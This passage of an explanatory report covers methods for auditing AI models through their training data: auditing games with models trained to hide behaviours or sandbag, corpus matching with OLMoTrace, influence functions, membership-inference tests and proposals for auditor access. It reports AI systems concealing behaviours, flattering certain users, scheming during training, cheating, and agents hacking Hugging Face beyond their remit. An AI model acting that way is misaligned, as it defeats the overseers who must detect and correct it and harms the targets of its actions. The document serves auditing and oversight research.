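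The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly to conceal it.

Some of the best auditing tools seem to work by recovering training data from the model. One model responded to Anthropic's researchers only with praise and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic, as users did in its training conversations. The auditing agent then found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. An auditor with access to the training conversations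 could have read them directly.

Researchers had put the behaviours into all these models. There have also been too few blind games with human teams to give reliable detection rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a game about models that hide their abilities, with one team of auditors and ten altered models. The researchers could not repeat the game.

### Matching an answer to the corpus

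For an ordinary model, outsiders can search the training data only if the developer releases them, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all the model's training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

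In one of their examples, OLMo writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace handles the answer as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus. The clause about the Space Needle is one.
2. It keeps the rarest stretches, up to 5 percent of the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
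4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The tool measures a phrase's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. If the three tokens of "in the city" make up 2, 5 and 0.02 percent of the corpus, the product is 1 in 5 million. If "Space" and "Needle" make up 0.01 and 0.0001 percent, the product is 1 in 10 billion, so "Space Needle" counts as rarer even though it is shorter.

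The user can open a matching document and usually see the web address it came from. It can also help to know which training stage used the document. For example, when OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem, the tool found one line of the calculation in the post-training data.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. A model trained on thousands of pages about Seattle would probably write the same sentence if the developer had removed the ten that match. The real cause may share no words with the output, as with the number lists that passed on a preference for cats. Matching can also miss the source of copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks it into short, common fragments, and in longer passages the true source no longer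 ranks first.

### Estimating which documents caused an output

To establish a cause, a researcher could remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes. Nobody can afford to do this for each of three billion documents. *Influence functions* estimate the result from the finished model:

influence(d, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here *d* is a training document and *q* is the output under investigation. The gradient g(d) measures how the model's loss on the document responds to small changes in each weight, and g(q) does the same for the output. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the training loss curves. A high positive score means the output would probably be less likely if the model had been trained without the document.

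For example, suppose a model has two weights, with g(q) = (2, 1) and g(d) = (1, 3). If the loss has a curvature of 1 in both directions, the influence is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If the curvature along the second weight is 10 instead, the influence falls to 2 + 3/10 = 2.3, because the rest of the data constrain that weight more tightly.

The formula assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. Researchers must also approximate H, which is far too large to compute for a real model. And if a fact appears in fifty documents, they learn little about it by measuring the effect of removing one.

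In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the estimates by retraining. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported certain facts. They kept the cases that only the first model got right and checked whether the estimates ranked the removed sentences highly. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property. The share was at most 30 percent for another pattern and at most 35 percent for facts.

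Many of the misses were relevant in a looser sense. For facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France. The estimates may not have been wrong about these. The full Wikipedia model correctly recalled about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. When the researchers removed every sentence that named both things, and many that named only one, the retrained model failed to recall only 261 of them. It must have learned the rest from less direct evidence.

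Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this ambiguity by fine-tuning a model on invented facts whose sources they knew. The attribution method TRAK found about 90 percent of the sources when each fact was stated in one document, but under 10 percent when each was stated in fifty. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

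Part of the trouble was a factor of 1 − *p* in the usual gradient, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. If *p* is 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the tokens the model has learned best contribute almost nothing. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

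That is a large improvement, but at a small scale. OLMo's corpus is about 800 times the size of the largest one that Sindlinger and colleagues used, and Liu and colleagues consider influence functions unworkable for trillions of tokens. The two tests also covered grammar and facts, whereas an auditor is more likely to ask about deception or flattery. For now, the estimates are best used to shortlist documents, which an auditor could check by retraining a small model without them. The auditor should also choose the attribution method in advance. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the desired claim.

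### Testing whether a model trained on a document

Without the corpus, an outsider can still test whether certain documents were in it, because models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they have never seen. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, turn this into a test with a controlled rate of false accusations. They split long documents into passages, score how familiar each one seems to the model, and combine the scores so that a few very familiar passages count heavily. They then compare the document with others that they know were absent from training:

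p = (1 + absent documents that score at least as high) / (1 + all absent documents)

If one of 99 documents absent from the training data scores at least as high as the tested document, *p* is 2/100, or 0.02. A low *p* suggests that the model trained on the tested document.

The table gives results for three of their four datasets. The third column shows the chance that a document used in training scores higher than one that was not. Guessing would give 50 percent. The last column applies to collections in which half the documents had been used in training, with the expected share of false accusations held to 10 percent.

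| Documents | Training | Used document scores higher | Caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Used documents identified in a mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 75.5% | 15.6% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 84.8% | 15.2% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 97.0% | 53.5% | About 75% |

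Showing that a model had been trained on part of a collection was much easier than identifying which part. When a model had been trained on half of the scientific papers in a collection, the test flagged about 75 percent of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer used its journals without being able to identify most of the articles used.

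Niu and colleagues conclude that post-training data leave stronger traces, possibly because the model sees them repeatedly. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since the medical records were easier to detect after two passes than the educational text was after ten. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate, the educational text was no easier to detect than the scientific papers. The researchers also used a different model in each case, and for the fine-tuning data they could compare the model with the version from before fine-tuning.

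The fourth dataset, of books, shows how such a test can go wrong. The researchers treated books from 2021 or earlier as probable training data and books from 2023 as absent from it, so the older ones might be more familiar to a model merely because of their age. In another check, they filled the comparison group with unusually long medical answers, and the share of false accusations rose above 10 percent in some collections.

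The method suits an auditor who has a particular dataset and wants to test a suspicion that a developer used it. It cannot find a dataset that nobody suspects. Like Cheng and colleagues' method for dating a model's data, it needs the model's token probabilities.

### What an auditor needs from a record

Each of these methods depends on some feature of the training record. The table compares those features with the criteria used by the Dublin evaluators and the Transparency Index.

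| Feature | Why an auditor needs it | What the scores reward |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable data | To find documents that describe or show a behaviour | The Index has two indicators for access to data or the ability to replicate them. In Dublin, evaluators check links to public datasets |
| A stable identifier for each document | To trace a document to its origin, or retrain without it | Very little. Dublin has optional points for the web addresses of individual works |
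| Versions | To search the data that this model used and not a later release | Dublin deducts points if the version of a public dataset is missing |
| Training stage and number of passes | To judge how strongly a document could have affected the model, and which audit tools to try | The Index gives a point for describing the stages. The EU template does not ask which data belong to which |

The scores mostly count statements about the data, but the methods above need the data themselves. OLMoTrace would be impossible without OLMo 2's training data, yet at most two of the 17 points that Islam and Zaman gave OLMo 2 were for the data themselves.

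The three OLMo models that the tool covers share their pretraining data but have slightly different post-training data, so an auditor who searched the wrong model's post-training data could miss the examples that made one model behave differently.

### How much access auditors should have

Few leading developers are likely to publish their corpora, so the practical dispute is over what they should show to auditors in private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication cannot create enough trust by itself, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have "deep, secure access" to non-public information, including training processes, the insides of models and interviews with staff. They propose four assurance levels:

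- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) likens it to the external tests that laboratories already use, with limited access.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
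- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives developers' reasons for limiting access. Repeating a company's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power. It may also reveal sensitive techniques, or require infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. The Forum adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that internal teams know their own systems best.

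Cost is a weak reason for developers not to make their training data searchable, since OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens on one server without graphics processors. Secrecy is a better reason, because a developer's advantage comes partly from how it chooses and mixes its data. A search tool can also expose personal information and copyrighted text, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and developers facing copyright lawsuits will not want to make such text easier to find.

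Some of these concerns have technical answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side can read. Google did not see the questions, and the auditors, from an institute led by Brundage, did not see the model's weights. But the auditors could not inspect all of Google's code and had to trust the company for part of the verification. The test did not involve training data, but a similar arrangement might let auditors search a corpus without copying it.

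Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine training itself. It argues that a model may start scheming during training and learn to conceal it by the time most testing takes place, before release. MINT Research summarises Apollo's proposal as three tiers of access: first unfinished versions of the model, then the training data and the model's attempts at its training tasks, and finally the developer's responses to warning signs. Apollo hopes to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in the outcome.

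After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what the agents had done. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI examined that question itself and reported that a training run had reinforced complex cheating, but outsiders could not check this account without access to the training data.

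Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. Carly Tryens, who works at Brundage's institute, argues that such rules call for secure and private audits but give little detail on how to achieve them. She wants lawmakers to be ambitious about access.
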